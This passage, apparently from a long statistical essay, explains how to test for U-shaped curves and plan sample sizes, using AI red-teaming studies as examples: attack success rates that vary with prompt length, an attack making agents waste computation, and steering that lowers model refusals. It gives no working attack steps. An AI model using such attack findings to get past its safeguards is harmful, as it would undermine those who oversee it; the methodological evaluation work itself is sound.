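Confidence intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list the contrary belief among common misreadings in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, and *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* repeats the warning for biologists. Some researchers draw narrower intervals so that readers can compare results by eye. The medical review *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure* calculated 84% intervals as well as 95% ones, because two 84% intervals stop overlapping roughly when the p-value falls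 to 0.05.

The mistake also appears in AI security research. *OTora* (2026) tested an attack meant to make AI agents waste computation without making their answers worse. It compared accuracy on 50 tasks with and without the attack, found overlapping intervals for all six combinations of model and task type, and took this as confirmation that accuracy was preserved, within the precision of the test. But in one case accuracy was 92% without the attack (interval 82 to 97%) and 94% with it (84 to 98.5%). If the two sets of results are independent, those figures are compatible with the attack lowering accuracy by about 9 points.

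A better approach is to put an interval around the difference itself. One good method, which Robert Newcombe described in 1998, combines two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are *p̂*₁ and *p̂*₂ and their Wilson intervals run from *l*₁ to *u*₁ and from *l*₂ to *u*₂, the interval for the difference extends

- downwards from *p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂ by √((*p̂*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p̂*₂)²)
- upwards from it by √((*u*₁ − *p̂*₁)² + (*p̂*₂ − *l*₂)²).

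When successes fall from 4 of 5 runs to 2 of 5, the observed drop is 40 points, and the interval for the drop extends from −16 to +73. The first few hundred tokens of harmless text may therefore have cut the success rate by as much as 73 points or raised it by as much as 16.

The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues also gives the probability that one rate is higher than the other. With a uniform prior for each rate, results of 4 of 5 and 2 of 5 give an 88% probability that the first rate is higher. This seems more encouraging than the p-value of 0.52 from Fisher's test, but the Bayesian calculation assumes that the rates differ and estimates only which is higher. Fisher's test also tends to give high p-values in small samples. The 88% applies to one pair of doses picked in advance, whereas a U-shaped curve requires a fall between some doses and a rise between others.

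### How often noise produces a U

If the dose has no effect, every level has the same number of runs, and no two observed rates are equal, then every ordering of the rates is equally likely. With *k* dose levels there are *k*! orderings (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*), and some have exactly one turning point.

To count the U-shaped ones, start with the lowest point. Each of the other *k* − 1 values must lie either to its left or to its right. Once the values on each side are chosen, their order is fixed, since they must fall towards the lowest point on the left and rise away from it on the right. This gives 2^(*k* − 1) arrangements. Two of them put all the other values on one side, which makes a steady rise or fall, and that leaves 2^(*k* − 1) − 2 U-shaped orderings. Turning each one upside down gives an inverted U, so the total with a single turning point is

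2(2^(*k* − 1) − 2).

| Dose levels | Orderings with one turning point | All orderings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| 5 | 28 | 120 | 23% |
| 6 | 60 | 720 | 8% |

With three doses, a flat true curve is twice as likely to produce a U or an inverted U as a steady rise or fall. With five doses, only two of the 120 possible orderings of the average results steadily rise or fall. More runs per dose make an accidental U shallower, but they do not make it rarer if the true curve is perfectly flat.

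With only five runs per dose, ties are common, and the running example has several. If the true rate is 56% at all five lengths, and equal neighbours count as a flat stretch, 38% of experiments will show exactly one change of direction by chance. Half of those, or 19% of all experiments, will be U-shaped, while only 5% of all experiments will show a steady rise.

Failure-First's curve has a more specific shape, with both ends higher than all three middle levels. Without ties, 12 of the 120 possible orderings have this shape, because the two highest values can fill the ends in two ways and the other three can fill the middle in six. Ties lower the probability from 10% to about 5%. That 5% should not be read as a p-value for the U, because the pattern was chosen after the data were in. If the dip had been at 2,000 tokens alone, or had extended from 2,000 to 8,000, the project could have interpreted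 the result similarly.

Its formal definition of the "effective range" would have permitted this. If we apply the definition to observed rates and treat the longest prompts as the lengths at which the instructions no longer fit, it requires only that at least one of the three middle levels have a lower rate than both ends. With five runs per level and a true rate of 56% at every level, that happens in 44% of experiments.

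### Reporting the striking curve

These probabilities apply to a single curve. A laboratory that tests four models against three types of attack produces twelve curves. If dose has no effect, every level has five runs and the curves are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the twelve will have both ends above all three middle levels. Counting the inverted form as well raises the probability to 71%. If any fall followed by a rise counts, it is 92%. Readers cannot distinguish a paper that presents only the most interesting of the twelve curves from one based on a single experiment.

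Researchers can also get several curves from the same runs. They can count partial compliance as a success or leave it out, average over all scenarios or look at one kind of robot, and combine neighbouring doses or drop one. A second scoring rule gives a U another chance to appear by accident, though a smaller chance than a second experiment would, because curves from the same answers tend to resemble one another. A team may then select an accidental U without intending to deceive anyone, because it keeps working on the version that seems to make sense.

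Nothing in Failure-First's account suggests that it picked its U from a large collection of curves. It reported a result that contradicted its prediction, and made its choices afterwards, when explaining the curve. The document ends with the remark that a U in place of an expected straight line is "the most interesting thing a dataset can do". That kind of interest affects which results a whole field publishes, even if every team that publishes reports all its data. Flat curves leave researchers little to write about, so bent curves will be more common in publications than in experiments.

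Readers can judge how likely an accidental U is only if they know how many models, attacks, doses and scoring rules the researchers examined. Those numbers matter more than the number of runs behind the published curve, because ten times as many runs won't make an accidental U rarer.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Some researchers try to guard against chance results by reporting only statistically significant differences. In a small study this can exaggerate effects, because only a very large observed difference can be significant. With two groups of five runs, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only when the counts are 5 against 0, 5 against 1 or 4 against 0, so the observed gap must be at least 80 percentage points. If the true gap is 40 points, any significant result overstates it by at least a factor of two.

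Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of error in statistically significant results. The type M (magnitude) error is the average factor by which significant results exaggerate the true effect. The type S (sign) error is the probability that a significant result points in the wrong direction. Both depend on the size of the true effect, which researchers should estimate from outside evidence because the study's own estimate may be inflated.

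When estimates are normally distributed and power is 80%, the usual target, significant results exaggerate the effect by only 12% on average and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem below 50% power, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%. The figures below are for Fisher's test with five independent runs at each of two doses.

| True rates at the two doses | Chance of significance | Average exaggeration | Wrong direction, if significant |
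|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 14% | 2.1 times | under 0.1% |
| 60% and 40% | 5% | 4.1 times | 3% |
| 55% and 45% | 3% | 8.2 times | 16% |

With 100 runs per dose, the 20-point difference in the middle row would reach significance about 80% of the time, and the exaggeration would fall to about 1.1 times.

Even a large sample can be too small to measure a tiny effect. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point, but the standard error of the survey's 8-point difference was 3.3 points. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the effect eightfold on average. If it were 0.3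 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and overstate the effect 25-fold on average. A safety study that looks for a dip of 1 or 2 points with a few hundred runs has much the same problem.

Not all statisticians find these measures useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help neither with planning a study nor with interpreting its results. Its preferred alternatives include reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could be significant. With five runs per dose, that is the 80-point gap, which shows the problem without a guess about the true effect. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) also admits to rarely wanting to use the two measures directly, but because they still sort results by statistical significance, which Gelman considers a bad way to summarise data.

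Failure-First's U passed no significance test, so filtering for significance cannot have inflated it. But selecting a curve for its shape inflates it in the same way. If the true rate is 56% at every level and each level gets five runs, both ends will sometimes exceed all three middle levels by chance. In those experiments, the ends average 37 points higher than the middle levels, although the true difference is zero. The difference in Failure-First's data is 40 points, about what we would expect from an accidental U of this form. With 100 runs per level, the average accidental U would be only about 7 points deep.

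## Testing for a rise, a fall and a change of direction

Standard significance tests give p-values from about 0.04 to 1 on the 25-run experiment because they test for different things: any difference between the doses, an overall trend, a bend in the curve, or a fall followed by a rise, which is the only one of these that is a U.

### Differences and trends

Pearson's chi-squared test checks whether all five true rates could be equal. If they were, the best estimate of the common rate would be 14/25, or 56%, and each dose would have 2.8 successes and 2.2 failures on average. The test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all ten counts:

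2 · (1.2²/2.8 + 1.2²/2.2) + 3 · (0.8²/2.8 + 0.8²/2.2) ≈ 3.9.

With five doses the statistic has 4 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.42. The approximation behind this value is poor for such small counts, and an exact calculation gives 0.55. This means that 55% of all ways to distribute 14 successes over the 25 runs give rates at least this unequal. The test also ignores the order of the doses, so the counts 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 would give the same result.

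The Cochran–Armitage test does use the order. It gives each dose a score *x*, multiplies the score by the difference between observed and expected successes, and adds up the products. With the evenly spaced scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the sum is

−2 · 1.2 + 1 · 0.8 + 0 − 1 · 0.8 + 2 · 1.2 = 0.

The p-value is 1 because the fall on the left cancels the rise on the right. The same would happen with any symmetric U, regardless of its depth or the number of runs. If the scores are the actual token counts, the dose of 15,000 lies so far from the others that its high rate dominates the sum, giving a weak upward trend about 0.7 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.50). A non-significant trend test is therefore not evidence that the dose has no effect.

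A significant trend does not show that a curve is monotonic. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children and measured how strongly they predicted a word after it had appeared zero, one, two or three times. The upward trend was significant in all nine combinations of model size and training time (p < 0.002). Before training the models, Cacioli had also predicted that more than half of the 25 individual curves in each combination would rise at every step, but only 12 of 25 did in the largest models with the longest training.

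Comparisons of two doses are easier to interpret but have very little power at this sample size. For example, 4 of 5 against 2 of 5 gave a p-value of 0.52. With so few runs, Fisher's exact test can produce only a few different p-values, and freerangestats.info's *Distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis for discrete data* (2025) shows how unevenly these can be distributed. If two groups of five have the same true rate of 56%, the chance of a p-value below 0.05 is only about 2%, so the test is stricter than its nominal 5% level.

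Pooling the doses gives a smaller p-value. The two ends together have 8 successes in 10 runs and the three middle doses have 6 in 15, for a p-value of about 0.10. But this grouping was chosen after looking at the data, and Failure-First had predicted a different curve, so the p-value is too low. The comparison also doesn't test for a U. If the true rates were 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 90%, the curve would never fall, but the ends would average 65% and the middle 40%, and a study with 100 runs per dose would find a highly significant difference between them.

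### The rising curve that also fits

To check whether the data rule out the rise that Failure-First predicted, we can find the best-fitting curve that never falls, called an isotonic or order-restricted fit. Wherever the observed rate falls from one dose to the next, the method replaces both rates with their average, weighted by the number of runs, and repeats this until no falls remain. For the 25 runs, the first two rates, 80% and 40%, become 60%. This is higher than the third rate, 40%, so the method averages the first three and gets 53%. This is higher than the fourth rate, also 40%, so it averages the first four and gets 50%. The last rate, 80%, is already higher and doesn't change, so the fitted curve is 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 80%.

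The deviance measures how far such a curve is from the observed counts:

2 · Σ [*k* · ln(*k*/(*np*)) + (*n* − *k*) · ln((*n* − *k*)/(*n*(1 − *p*)))],

where *k* is the number of successes in *n* runs and *p* is the fitted rate. It is zero for a perfect fit. For the rising curve it is about 2.5, which means that the data would be about 3.5 times as probable if the true rates exactly matched the observed ones. That isn't much of an advantage for a curve that can bend anywhere it likes. If the true curve were flat, the best rising curve would fit at least this badly about 40% of the time, by the usual large-sample approximation.

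The 25 runs therefore do not rule out a rise, although they are evidence against the low starting rate that Failure-First predicted. A falling curve of 80%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% fits equally well. A flat curve at 56% has a deviance of about 4.1, which is also within the range expected by chance.

### Why a bend is not a U

The most common test for a U fits a parabola,

*y* = α + β*x* + γ*x*²,

and checks whether the squared term γ differs significantly from zero. Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (2014), pointed out that this reverses the logic. With enough data a U produces a significant squared term, but so do many curves that never change direction. A logarithm, for example, rises quickly and then more and more slowly. A parabola can follow the slowdown only by bending, and if the doses are spread widely enough it bends all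 the way over and starts to fall.

A made-up safety experiment with five evenly spaced doses shows the problem. The true success rate rises at every step but levels off:

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 50% | 60% | 65% | 66% |
| Best-fitting parabola | 22% | 46% | 61% | 67% | 65% |

The parabola peaks between the fourth and fifth doses. With 100 runs per dose, its squared term would typically be about 3.7 standard errors from zero, and many researchers would report an inverted U. More runs would only make them more confident in this mistake, because it comes from fitting a parabola rather than from sampling.

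Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found this error in a study of AI use and creativity at work, with 188 pairs of workers and supervisors. The study reported that creativity peaked at moderate AI use, based on a significant squared term. But 38% of the workers had rated their AI use between 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale, and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. The steep rise among the light users had forced the parabola to turn downwards among the heavy users. When Simonsohn removed the light users, the inverted U disappeared, although the data for the heavy users had not changed.

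The same test makes the 25-run experiment look convincing. With evenly spaced doses, a logistic regression (the standard regression for success-or-failure data) gives a p-value of about 0.049 for the squared term, so a team that ran only this test could have reported a statistically significant U. An ordinary linear regression gives about 0.06, which rises to about 0.18 when the real token counts replace the even spacing. The significance depends on how the analyst spaces the doses, and even a significant squared term would show only a bend, which is not enough to establish a U.

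### Both arms have to pass

A curve is U-shaped only if it falls up to a turning point and rises after it. A valid test therefore checks the fall and the rise separately, and finds a U only if both are statistically significant. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

Each arm can be tested at the 5% level, without the stricter threshold that running two tests usually calls for, because a U-shape is claimed only if both tests pass. If the left arm is really flat or rising, a one-sided test will wrongly detect a fall at most 5% of the time, so both tests will pass at most 5% of the time, however steep the right arm is. The same is true if the right arm is really flat or falling. If both arms are flat and the tests are independent, both will pass only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%).

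This protection makes the test hard to pass. In the 25-run experiment, we can compare each end with all three middle doses together, which makes the test easier to pass because it treats the middle as one level. Even so, the counts are 4 of 5 at each end against 6 of 15 in the middle, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.15 for each arm, so neither passes. The pooled comparison gave stronger evidence only because it combined the two ends, which let each make up for the weakness of the other.

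Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, applied the two-arm rule to the parabola, whose slope at dose *x* is β + 2γ*x*. Their test for a U requires this slope to be significantly negative at the lowest dose and significantly positive at the highest. Equivalently, one can check that a 90% confidence interval for the turning point, −β/(2γ), lies entirely within the range of doses. In an example on national income and inequality, the squared term was 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the slope at the highest income was only 1.85 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.03). The inverted U was still significant, but the evidence for it was weaker than the usual test of the squared term suggested.

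The slope test rules out curves whose estimated turning point is too close to the edge of the data. But it still assumes that the true curve is a parabola, or another shape chosen in advance, and in the made-up experiment this assumption leads to a false result once the sample is large enough. With 100 runs per dose, the parabola's downward slope at the last dose would usually not be significant. With 1,000 runs per dose, the slope would be about 4.4 standard errors from zero, and the data would pass the test for an inverted U even though the true curve never falls.

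On the 25 runs, a linear regression with evenly spaced doses gives a slope-test p-value of about 0.04 for each arm, so the U passes. With the real token counts, the weaker arm has a p-value of about 0.12 and the U fails. The U can pass with evenly spaced doses because the regression assumes a parabola, so the runs at all five doses contribute to the estimated slope at each end. The parabola drops by 46 percentage points per step at the first dose and flattens gradually, whereas the observed rate drops by 40 points in one step and then stays level. Lind and Mehlum also note that the test is only approximately valid for success-or-failure outcomes, and only with large samples.

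Mack and Wolfe proposed a test in 1981 that assumes no particular curve. It was designed for a single peak, but reversing the outcomes turns the peak into a valley. For a valley at a stated dose, the test takes every pair of doses on the same arm and counts how often a run at the dose farther from the valley has the higher outcome, with ties counting half. When the outcomes are successes and failures and all five doses have the same number of runs, a valley at the third dose reduces the whole calculation to

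*k*₁ + *k*₅ − 2*k*₃,

where *k*ᵢ is the number of successes at dose *i*. The second and fourth doses cancel out. For the 25 runs this gives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, which is about 1.4 standard errors above zero (one-sided p ≈ 0.07). That p-value is valid only if the researchers named the third dose in advance. When the position is unknown, Mack and Wolfe estimate it from the data and require a stronger result.

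Even a significant Mack–Wolfe result would not show that the curve both falls and rises. The test compares a flat curve with one that never rises before the valley and never falls after it, so a change on one side is enough. With enough runs, a curve that stays at 40% for four doses and reaches 90% at the fifth would give a significant result. The test works well for researchers who already know that the curve has a single valley or peak and want to know whether the dose has any effect.

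### The two-lines test

Nelson and Simonsohn suggested replacing the parabola with two straight lines, one for low doses and one for high doses. They tried this on a study that had cited significant squared terms as evidence that basketball and football teams do worse when they have too many talented players. The second line sloped significantly downwards for basketball (p = 0.026) but not for football (p = 0.53), so the football data supported only the rise.

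Their first version divided the data at the turning point of a fitted parabola. In simulations, Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, found that this was the least powerful of the methods compared, and developed a better one. Simonsohn's code, *R/twolines.R*, carries it out in these steps:

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve to the data.
2. Use a parabola only to decide whether to look for a valley or a peak.
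3. Within the middle 80% of the observations, find the lowest point of the smooth curve (for a valley) and mark all doses whose fitted values lie within one standard error of it.
4. Divide the data at the median of the marked observations, fit a separate line to each side, and record how many standard errors each slope is from zero. Call these numbers *z*₁ and *z*₂.
5. Move the break to the quantile *z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) of the marked observations. If the second line is the stronger one, the break moves to the right and gives the first line more data.
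6. Fit both lines again. Report a U if the slopes have opposite signs and both have p-values below 0.05.

Simonsohn calls the fifth step the Robin Hood procedure because it moves data from the stronger line to the weaker one. The two lines do not have to meet at the break. Each line only estimates the average slope on its side, which is meaningful even if the true curve isn't straight. Forcing them to meet would let data on one side influence the slope on the other, which is also what makes the parabola unreliable.

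Simonsohn ran simulations of the stricter kind of parabola test that Lind and Mehlum had proposed. It reported a U for logarithmic curves up to 100% of the time, and under other conditions it missed real U-shapes even in unlimited samples. A version of the two-lines test with a third line, which allowed for a flat section in the middle, had much less power than the original. On the creativity data, the two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81.

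After Simonsohn published his simulations of the two-lines test, Yair Heller found a case in which the test reported a false U about 20% of the time. The curve had a flat section where the data were noisier than elsewhere. Simonsohn fixed the problem by using robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise throughout, and the current code includes them. Safety experiments need this correction because the variance of a single run, *p*(1 − *p*), changes with the success rate *p* and is about five times as large at 50% as at 95%. The journal version, Simonsohn's 2018 paper *Two Lines*, also received a *Corrigendum* (2019).

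The method is much less appealing with success-or-failure outcomes and five doses. It fits the final lines by ordinary linear regression even when every outcome is 0 or 1, so a line can predict a rate above 100%. If every dose has the same number of runs, the middle-80% rule also means the break can fall near only three of the doses. An arm may then contain only two doses, and its "average slope" reflects only the difference between their rates.

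In the 25 runs with evenly spaced doses, the counts are symmetric, so the break is at the third dose. The first line falls by 20 percentage points per step and the second rises by 20, each with a p-value of about 0.24. The two-lines test therefore does not detect a U in these data, although they passed Lind and Mehlum's test.

Clustering is another obstacle. The robust standard errors allow for unequal noise but still treat the runs as independent, which they aren't if the same attack goals appear at every dose. *The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences*, a study of single women in many countries, could not combine the two-lines test with a model that grouped the women by country, so it ran the test without the grouping. A safety team that fixes the turning point in advance can avoid the problem by calculating the change on each arm separately for every attack goal and using the variation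 between goals as the measure of uncertainty.

### Choosing the turning point

Choosing the turning point by looking at the curve makes both arms seem steeper than they are. Suppose the true rate is 56% at all five doses, with five runs at each. The lowest of the three middle rates will average 38%, so the curve will seem, on average, to fall by 18 points to that dose and rise by 18 points after it, although the dose has no effect.

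The test for curves that change direction in *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019) requires the turning points to be known, or estimated accurately enough beforehand. *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models* (2014) likewise warns about studies of language learning, where researchers often try several break points and keep the one that fits best.

Quent (2021), in *Finding a U-shape with Bayesian interrupted regression*, simulated 100,000 experiments with success-or-failure data and no true effect, and tried ten break points in each. At least one of the ten gave a significant slope to the left of the break point in 25% of the experiments, and to the right in 26%. Lowering the significance threshold for each slope from 0.05 to about 0.008 brought the error rate back to 5%.

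Requiring both slopes to pass hides much of this inflation when the true curve is flat. In a related simulation that shuffled real data, Quent found a false U only 3.8% of the time. The risk is greater when one arm is real and steep. That arm will pass at almost any reasonable break point, so only the other arm protects against a false U, and searching over break points weakens that protection.

Quent also tried splitting the data, using one half to find the turning point and the other to test the slopes. This is valid without correction because the test data play no part in choosing the turning point. It had less power than testing all ten points with the stricter threshold, partly because estimates of the turning point from half the data were off by 0.75 on average, on a scale where most values lay between −1.2 and 1.2.

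Predicting a change of direction from theory uses no data. Failure-First could have predicted one at 4,096 tokens, because that was known before the experiment to be the most its model could read. It could then have tested whether the rate fell between zero and 2,000 tokens and rose between 2,000 and 15,000.

### When a test finds no U

Failing to find a U does not show that the curve is monotonic. The two-arm test misses a real U whenever either arm falls short of significance, which is the most likely outcome in a small study. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, describes an extreme version of this problem, in which some researchers compare each dose with the next and expect every step to be significant. Neighbouring doses near the bottom of a smooth U have almost the same rate, so the differences between them can be significant only in very large samples.

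Kostyshak's own test starts from the opposite assumption, that the curve is either monotonic or U-shaped. It smooths the data until the curve has no peak and at most one valley, and rejects the assumption if this takes an implausibly large amount of smoothing. A non-significant result is therefore compatible with a U, a steady rise or a flat line, and does not support any one of them over the others.

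To support a claim that a curve is monotonic, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin, the largest reversal they would consider harmless, before seeing the results. Suppose a curve is meant to rise, and a deployer would ignore any fall of less than 10 percentage points. The researchers then have to show, for every pair of doses, that the rate at the higher dose is less than 10 points below the rate at the lower one. Each comparison is a one-sided test at the 5% level, and passes if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the fall is below 10 points. All the comparisons must pass, so again no correction for multiple tests is necessary.

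The 25 runs are far from meeting this standard, since the 90% interval for the fall between zero and 500 tokens reaches 70 points. Even 100 independent runs per dose would not be enough for a margin of 10 points, because if two doses each had 50 successes, the 90% interval for the difference would still extend about 12 points in each direction.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used such margins in a steering experiment. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and the dose is the strength of the addition. They derived their pattern from the model's reactions to harmful words, and its sign determines whether refusals become more or less common. Before generating any answers, they chose one dose for the model Qwen3.5-4B. They predicted that this dose would reduce refusals of harmless requests by at least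 2 percentage points, and set a margin of 0.02 for deterioration on three other tests.

Refusals of harmless requests fell by 2.9 points, and two of the other tests stayed within the margin. The third, StrongREJECT, scores how harmful a model's answers are. Its average score rose by only 0.005, but the one-sided upper bound was 0.024, just outside the margin, so Zhang and colleagues reported that StrongREJECT had missed its target. A conventional statistical test would have found no significant change, because the interval, from −0.015 to +0.026, included zero, and many papers would have described harmfulness as unaffected.

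### Probabilities for whole curves

Bayesian methods are more direct because they can estimate how probable it is, given the data, that the true rates have a certain order. The calculation starts with a prior for the five rates, updates it with the counts, draws many sets of rates from the updated distribution and calculates the share that have that order.

If each dose has an independent uniform prior, the probability that both ends lie above all three middle doses is 10% before the experiment and about 59% after the 25 runs. This increase is weaker support for the U than it looks, because the prior gives no weight to a flat curve.

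Another prior could give a 50% chance to a flat curve at some unknown rate and divide the other 50% as before. The data are about 1.7 times as probable under the flat curve as under five unrelated rates, so the probability of a flat curve rises to 63% and the probability of two high ends drops to 22%. Both priors are defensible, and the 25 runs are too few for them to lead to similar results.

The prior also affects the result for a steady rise. If the five rates are treated as unrelated, the probability of a steady rise is 0.8% before the data and about 0.3% after. But under this prior, a typical rising curve climbs from about 17% to 83%, and the four successes at zero tokens are strong evidence against such a low start. The rising curve that fits the data best starts at 50% and stays there for four doses, which is very unlikely under this prior. Researchers who report the probability of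 an ordering should therefore also report its prior probability and show how the result changes under at least one other reasonable prior.

Researchers can also apply a Bayesian test to each arm. Quent's version uses Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without a slope predict the data. When the threshold was a Bayes factor of 6, the search over ten break points produced a false slope in only 4.7% of simulations, without any correction. That result holds for Quent's prior and sample size, so other researchers would have to repeat the simulation with their own.

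The share of bootstrap-resampled curves that keep to one direction provides a similar summary without a prior. Zhang and colleagues calculated this share for the steering doses in eight models, and it was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every one. This is more informative than a significant trend, because a single reversal anywhere in a resampled curve excludes that curve from the share. The result applies only to the doses they tested, which in most models were a half dose and a full dose in each direction. For Qwen3.5-4B they added more doses, up to six times the one chosen in advance, and refusals of harmless requests continued to fall throughout.

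A high share of monotonic curves among the resamples is strong evidence of a monotonic trend, but a low share is not evidence of a U. If we resample the 25 runs as independent observations, only about 2% of the curves are monotonic. However, even if the true curve were flat, only about 10% of experiments this small would show a steady rise or fall.

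## How many runs a believable curve needs

With five runs per dose, Fisher's exact test finds a significant difference between two doses only if they differ by at least four successes. Both arms of a U would therefore be significant only if both ends had 5 of 5 successes and the bottom had at most 1, or if both ends had at least 4 and the bottom had none. If the true rates were 80%, 40% and 80%, as the 25-run experiment seemed to show, this would happen about 7% of the time. Even if the true rate fell from 90% to 10%, the difference on one arm would be significant only 74% of the time.

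### A formula for one arm

Suppose that the true success rates at two levels are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* independent runs at each. The observed difference then varies around the true one with a standard error of

*s* = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

A test calls the difference significant when it exceeds *z*α · *s*, where *z*α depends on the significance level. If the true difference were exactly at this threshold, the observed one would fall short half the time. For a higher power, the true difference has to lie above the threshold by a further *z*β · *s*, where *z*β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to (*z*α + *z*β) · *s* and solving for *n* gives the number of runs per level:

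*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a dip half as deep takes roughly four times as many runs.

Many experimenters skip this calculation and put about 30 subjects in each group. *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) reports this habit throughout experimental economics and shows that it makes sense only for effects of about 0.7 standard deviations. For success rates near 50%, that is a difference of about 35 percentage points.

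### Power for both arms

A U has to pass two tests, one for the fall and one for the rise. Drug companies have the same problem when a medicine must improve two symptoms to win approval. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of two independent tests with 80% power each. Both succeed only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the agency suggests a power of about 90% for each. At 90% power, each test has a 10% chance of missing a real effect, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 20%, even if the tests are not independent.

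Requiring a trial to show two effects instead of one lowers its power. The FDA does not allow companies to make up for this by relaxing the significance threshold to 0.06 or 0.07, so they have to enlarge the trial. In an example from *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, each group grows from 64 patients to 83.

The tests for the two arms of a U are correlated because they share the runs at the bottom. An unusually low count there makes both the fall and the rise look steeper. For true rates of 80%, 40% and 80%, with 27 runs per level, each arm passes its test about 91% of the time and both pass about 85% of the time, slightly more often than if the tests were independent. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* proves a related result for medical trials, that correlation between two outcomes raises the power to pass both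 tests, while clustering within each outcome lowers it.

The table below shows how many runs are needed for 90% power in each arm, using a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The two-arm rule would also allow 5%, which would lower the numbers for a U by about 18%. The table uses 2.5% because it is the usual level for one-sided tests in drug trials and matches the two-lines test, which requires a two-sided p-value below 0.05 for each line.

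| True rates at one end, the bottom and the other end | U, runs per level | U with an exact test | Steady rise between the same rates, runs per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 40%, 80% | 27 | about 35 | 17 |
| 50%, 30%, 50% | 121 | about 134 | 73 |
| 30%, 20%, 30% | 389 | about 412 | 233 |
| 10%, 5%, 10% | 578 | about 621 | 346 |

For the first row, *z*α + *z*β is 3.24 and its square is 10.5. The variances add up to 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.16, so *n* = 10.5 × 0.40/0.16 ≈ 26.3, which rounds up to 27. An experiment with five levels would need 135 runs for the first row and 2,890 for the last. The last row needs more runs because its success rate changes by only 5 percentage points from the bottom of the curve to either end, even though it doubles.

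The second column is higher for two reasons. List and colleagues use a version of the formula that calculates the threshold from the average of the two rates, as if they were equal, which raises 27 to 30. Fisher's exact test is also stricter than its stated level. *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design* gives Joseph Fleiss's correction for this, which adds roughly 2/(*p*₁ − *p*₂) runs per level.

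### Why a trend takes fewer runs

The last column applies to a trend test with 80% power, when the true rate rises in a straight line over five evenly spaced levels. With scores *x* of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the number of runs per level is

(*z*α + *z*β)² · Σ *x*²*p*(1 − *p*) / (Σ *xp*)².

For a rise from 40% to 80% this gives 7.85 × 2.06/1² ≈ 16.2, or 17 runs.

A trend needs fewer runs than a U mainly because it has to pass only one test. Comparing only the lowest and highest levels would take 20 runs at each for 80% power, and including the levels between them reduces this to 17. A study planned to detect a trend is therefore too small to detect a U of the same height. With 17 runs per level, each arm of the 80–40–80% curve has a power of only about 74% by the formula.

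### The plan for the 25-run experiment

Failure-First's analysis plan called for at least 10 runs per dose and ideally 20. Suppose the true curve is as steep as the observed one, the runs are independent, and the test compares each end with one middle dose chosen in advance.

| Runs per dose | One arm, by the formula | One arm, Fisher's exact test | Both arms, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
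| 5 | 29% | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 52% | 25% | 13% |
| 20 | 81% | 65% | 49% |

The formula overestimates the chance of detection for samples this small, and Fisher's test is stricter than necessary. Other tests for small counts fall between the two. By either calculation, 10 runs per dose would probably have missed one of the arms even if the U was real. With 20 runs per dose, the chance of detecting both arms would be about 49% with Fisher's test and 71% by the formula.

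The project could increase its power by comparing each end with all three middle doses together. The formula then gives 73% power per arm with 10 runs per dose and 95% with 20. But this works only if the true curve is flat across the middle, and the researchers would have to choose this comparison before seeing the new data.

All of these figures are based on the true depth being the observed 40 points, but a U of the same form that arose by chance would look about as deep. If the true rates were 60%, 40% and 60%, the power per arm in the first comparison would be only 15% with 10 runs per dose and 25% with 20. A study would need 127 runs per dose to detect that curve reliably. Clustering could reduce power further, since 20 runs per dose would mean four runs of each of the five scenarios.

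### More goals or more repeats

Spreading a fixed number of runs over many attack goals usually works better than repeating a few goals. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related statistic when new prompts require no extra resources.

In a paired design, the formula for the number of goals becomes

(*z*α + *z*β)² · [*B* + *W*/*m*] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

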